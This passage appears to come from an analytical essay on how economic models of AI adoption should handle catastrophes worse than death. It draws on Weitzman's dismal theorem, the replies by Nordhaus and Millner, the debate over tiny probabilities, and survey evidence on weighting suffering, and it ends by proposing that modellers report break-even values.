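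Uncertainty about ethics is harder to apply. Suppose a person gives a 90% chance to a view on which a good future is worth +1 and a 10% chance to a view on which it is worth −1. The expected value is +0.8, so she should want humanity to survive. If the second view counts the future as −20 instead, the expected value is −1.1. The answer depends on how to compare units between the two moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed way to do this. A cautious person could reasonably refuse to let a small credence in an extreme view justify extinction, which nearly everyone else considers a catastrophe and which can't be undone.

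People who disagree about extinction can still cooperate on some of the measures in the table. Someone who puts B at 10 or 1,000 would oppose a method that saves people from extinction but leaves one in five of them in a dystopia, while someone who puts B at 1 would support it. Both would gain from cutting the risk of dystopia from 1% to 0.5%.

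## How far below death should a model let welfare fall?

No evidence shows how far below death welfare can fall, and a modeller who picks a number can get almost any cutoff she likes. Climate economists ran into this problem in 2009, when a model with no lower limit on utility implied that society should pay without limit to make the future slightly safer. Every fix they tried had drawbacks. A modeller of AI risk can instead report how bad the worst outcome would have to be to change the planner's decision.

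### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman studied how much a small chance of climate catastrophe should matter to policy. His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away, and uses the CRRA utility function. He proved that if nothing limits how far consumption can fall, society would give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. He called this result the dismal theorem.

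Suppose that γ is 2 and that society has a 1-in-100 chance of losing 90% of its consumption, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 99%, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 99.9%, and so on. Each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before, but it lowers utility by about ten times as much. Each disaster therefore adds about 0.1 to the expected loss of utility, and because the series never ends, the total is infinite.

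In Weitzman's model the probabilities shrink even more slowly. He argued that people cannot learn from a limited record how widely future outcomes might vary. Someone who estimates the range from past data has to allow for the chance that the true range is wider, and must therefore assign extreme outcomes a higher probability. Statisticians say such a distribution has a fat tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

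He estimated a probability of about 5% that the climate would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and about 1% that it would warm by more than 20°C. He described these figures as extremely crude, but argued that crude estimates of a possible catastrophe should make a cautious society more worried.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a lowest possible level of consumption, D (for death), and gave it a utility of zero. His model therefore has a death floor of its own. He worked out D from the value of a life, λ (lambda), measured as a multiple of a person's consumption. When γ is 2,

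D = 1 / (1 + λ).

If λ is 100, roughly what studies of people's spending on safety suggest, D is about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thought that the value of a whole civilization might be much higher than that. With λ at 1,000, he found that society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. The same calculation gives very different answers for other values of λ:

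| Value of a life (λ) | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman thought people could at best estimate λ to within a factor of ten. With a middle estimate of λ = 100, that still leaves a range from 5% to 83%. He pointed out that a limit on utility replaces infinity with a finite number, but that number depends on a limit nobody understands well.

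### Replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the first economic models of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions were too narrow for it to apply widely. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He objected to the theorem's assumptions that the tail is sufficiently fat and that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

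To show what follows when utility can fall without limit, Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. A planner with Weitzman's utility function would pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus suggested treating near-total loss of consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, because societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive.

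He also looked at how often economies have collapsed, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of cases. Larger falls were rarer, and their frequency dropped quickly enough with size that, by his estimates, γ would have to be about 4 or more to produce Weitzman's infinity. Most economists use lower values. This is reassuring about wars and depressions, but the data come from countries that survived, so they provide little evidence about an event that no country has been through.

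Another reply is that warming may have an upper limit. Christopher Costello and his co-authors showed in 2010 that the infinity disappears if it does. Nordhaus thought that ice-core records supported a limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, objected that the formulas Costello's group and others used to translate warming into economic damage leave people with some consumption at any temperature, even one hot enough to boil blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at a temperature the planet might reach, the infinity returns.

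Critics had noticed that Weitzman's infinite price applies only to the first extra unit of future consumption, so the total amount worth paying could still be finite. Millner also replied that this objection assumes society can send consumption to the future with certainty. If even strict climate policy leaves some chance of disaster, the total can be unlimited too. With a standard damage formula and a common estimate of the tail of warming, Millner found that a γ above 1.5 was enough to make it so. A planner who gives up AI is in the same position, because giving up AI does not guarantee a future free of tyranny.

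Millner found the critics' objections to the utility function more convincing. He proposed adding a constant to consumption, as if everyone had a small reserve that no disaster could touch, so that utility at zero consumption is finite. But the constant's size matters a great deal when it is small. In his example, with a γ of 4 and a very fat tail, raising it from 0.001 to 1 changed the value of guaranteed future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it further made little difference.

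These repairs weaken the theorem mathematically, but its basic idea still holds. When a catastrophe has no obvious limit, the answer depends on how the modeller values the very worst case. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

Climate economists had a natural limit on suffering that AI modellers lack, because people with nothing to eat die. Millner called it "manifestly absurd" to let consumption fall to zero while the population stays the same. Starvation would not limit how many suffer, or for how long, under a tyranny that feeds its prisoners or an AI that runs suffering digital workers.

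### When a tiny probability decides everything

In Jones's one-off model, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, the decision-maker refuses AI if the risk of extinction exceeds 4.9%. If the outcome worse than death is about 50 million times as bad as death (k ≈ 50 million), a one-in-a-billion chance of it is enough to make her refuse AI, even if AI carries no other risk.

Fifty million is conceivable for the futures that s-risk researchers describe, though it sounds absurd for a society of today's size. The 10²⁵ minds that a single star might support are about 10¹⁵ times the number of people alive now. If that many minds suffered as much as people today enjoy their lives, a chance of one in ten quadrillion would be enough to determine the planner's decision. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, or even tell whether adopting AI would raise or lower it, so the decision would depend on a guess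 about the direction of AI's effect.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory for ranking risky options has at least one of three unpleasant features. It can be reckless, giving up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. It can be timid, passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

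The same reasoning applies to harms. Suppose a planner thinks it is never worth making a catastrophe ten times as bad to reduce its probability to 99% of what it was. She then prefers a certain catastrophe to a 99% chance of one ten times as bad, and prefers that to a 98% chance of one a hundred times as bad. After 2,000 such steps, she has to prefer the original certain catastrophe to a chance of about one in 540 million of one 10^2000 times as bad. To avoid this conclusion, she has to accept that at some step a 1% reduction in probability justifies a tenfold increase in harm, or stop ranking the options consistently.

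### Four responses and their costs

A planner can bound utility, which limits how bad any outcome can be. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the utility of a year of life can never exceed 7, so a natural lower limit is −7, similar to the limit of −1 in health interviews. A permanent state at −7, with the same population, has a k of about 1.08. The cutoff falls from 4.9% to 4.4% if a tenth of catastrophes end in that state, and to 2.4% if all of them do. With this limit, including dystopia lowers Jones's cutoff by about half at most.

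That limit applies to each person and doesn't restrict the number of victims. To keep astronomical numbers of victims from determining her decision, the planner also has to limit the total harm she assigns to an outcome. If no outcome could have a k above 1,000, a dystopia with a probability below about 0.005% could never by itself make her refuse AI. But additional victims would matter less and less as the total approached the limit. A planner close to it would hardly care whether a tyranny held ten billion people or a hundred billion.

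Millner also found that the sum of utilities across society may have no lower limit, even if every individual's utility has one. He imagined a population in which people differ in their aversion to risk and a few are extremely averse. The population's total utility became infinitely negative while consumption was still above zero, because the most risk-averse people dominated the sum, however few they were.

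**Ignoring tiny probabilities.** Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century that people should treat any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. This deals with the asteroid. But someone can divide a 1% risk of dystopia into 200 scenarios, each with a chance of one in 20,000, and the planner would then ignore the whole risk. The same thing happens if 200 laboratories each take a risk small enough to ignore. Weitzman called the usual cutoffs in climate models arbitrary and did not think small, imprecise probabilities should be set to zero. Buffon's rule also would not remove the risk of a lasting dictatorship worse than death, because the rough figure of 0.25% for that risk is 25 times his threshold.

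In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argues that people should let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide, because the alternatives are worse. Someone who refuses has to give up either consistent ranking or a weak principle about trading probability against value. Her choices may also depend on distant events that she cannot affect. These are serious problems, but accepting fanaticism gives little practical guidance. Weitzman asked whether taking his own principle literally would stop all progress, and how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power. A planner choosing between AI and no AI would have to compare two chances of astronomical suffering that she cannot estimate, and ignore the risk of extinction, which she can at least discuss.

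**Ranking some suffering below any ordinary loss.** *Compassionate Principlism* quotes Karl Popper's denial that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical, and Derek Parfit's formulation that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another person's pain. A planner could apply this only to extreme suffering, so that no amount of growth or extra life makes up for torture.

In the formula, this is the same as an infinite k. The planner picks whichever option has the smallest chance of torture and uses everything else only to break ties, so a one-in-a-trillion difference in that chance outweighs the survival of humanity. She also has to draw a line between extreme and ordinary suffering. Wherever she draws it, she has to prefer any number of people suffering just below the line to one person suffering just above it, though their experiences would be almost identical.

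I would not call any of these four satisfactory.

### How heavily do people weigh suffering?

Surveys look like a way to measure k directly. Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants for *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022). Among other findings, participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall.

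Such answers imply a weight on suffering. Someone who requires a share x of the population to be happy, when happiness and suffering are equally intense, counts suffering x / (1 − x) times as heavily as happiness. The weight is 1.5 for a required share of 60%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%.

Weights like these lower the cutoff moderately. Suppose a tenth of AI catastrophes lead to a dystopia with an ordinary number of people, who suffer as intensely as people today enjoy their lives. Then k equals the weight, and the 4.9% cutoff falls to 4.5% with a weight of 1, 3.8% with a weight of 3 and 2.6% with a weight of 9. A k in the hundreds requires much more intense suffering, many more victims or much longer lives, none of which are measured by questions about a balanced population.

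The experiments also give reasons for caution about using participants' answers as a parameter. Participants cared about average welfare as well as the total, and this made some of their judgements strange. They preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than everyone else. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they preferred the better total more strongly. A modeller would have to decide whether to use the answers people gave before or after reflection.

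People would also disagree about k, so the modeller would have to combine their views. Suppose 90% of respondents put k at 1 and 10% put it at 1,000. The median is 1 and the average is about 101. If a tenth of catastrophes are worse than death, the planner's cutoff is 4.5% with the median and under 0.5% with the average. Health economists faced the same problem when a single answer of −39 dominated an average, and solved it by rescaling the answers.

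### Is it better to leave the value at zero?

Critics sometimes underrate the practical case for keeping the death floor. Economists can base the value of a life on what people pay for safety, but nobody buys protection against a world dictatorship, so no market gives a price for avoiding one. A model with a death floor needs only the value of life, and other economists can check where that came from. If modellers were free to choose k, those who wanted to stop AI could pick 1,000 and those who wanted to speed it up could pick 1, so the results would mostly reflect the modellers' own views.

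The missing term may also be small compared with other uncertainties. If a tenth of catastrophes were worse than death and k were 1, Jones's cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 4.5%. Lowering γ from 2 to almost 1 raises the 4.9% cutoff to 35%, so someone with limited time to improve the model might reasonably start with γ.

But setting s × k to exactly zero is also a guess. It means assuming either that no catastrophe could leave people worse off than dead or that it wouldn't matter if one did. Few people who had thought about it would defend that as their best estimate. And if AI removes none of the danger of dystopia that would exist without it, every positive value of s × k lowers the cutoff. Zero is then the most permissive value in the range, and so an odd choice for a best guess.

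The evidence on mortality is also less of an advantage than it appears. The value of a statistical life comes from small risks to individuals, often around one in 10,000, but growth-risk models apply it to the death of everyone at once. And if a model already contains an invented probability of extinction, as Jones's does, having to invent one for dystopia is not a good reason to leave dystopia out.

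### Reporting the break-even value

A modeller can avoid choosing k by turning the question around. She takes the actual risk from AI, p, as given, and calculates how large s × k would have to be to reverse the planner's decision. Setting the new cutoff equal to p in the one-off formula gives

s × k = (p0/p − 1) / (1 − p0).

With the 4.9% cutoff and an actual risk of 2%, the decision reverses when s × k exceeds 1.5. At a risk of 1%, it reverses when s × k exceeds 4.1. The table gives more cases, including the planner with almost logarithmic utility, whose cutoff is 35% when welfare cannot fall below death.

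| Actual risk of catastrophe | Break-even s × k, γ = 2 | Break-even k if a tenth of catastrophes are worse than death, γ = 2 | Break-even s × k, almost logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 500 | 540 |
| 0.5% | 9.2 | 92 | 106 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 41 | 52 |
| 2% | 1.5 | 15 | 25 |
| 4% | 0.23 | 2.3 | 12 |

People can use these numbers without agreeing on k. Suppose one reader thinks that 1% of catastrophes would be worse than death and another thinks 10%, and both put k at 10. Their values of s × k are 0.1 and 1, so both would adopt AI at a risk of 2% or less. At 4%, where the break-even value is 0.23, only the first would adopt it.

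The break-even value also depends on the risk of dystopia without AI. Suppose the actual risk is 2%, a tenth of catastrophes are worse than death, and a successful AI would remove a 0.1% chance of a dystopia arising without it. AI then adds a 0.2% chance of dystopia and removes 0.1%, so the break-even k rises from 15 to about 31. If AI would remove a 0.2% chance or more, no value of k reverses the decision to adopt.
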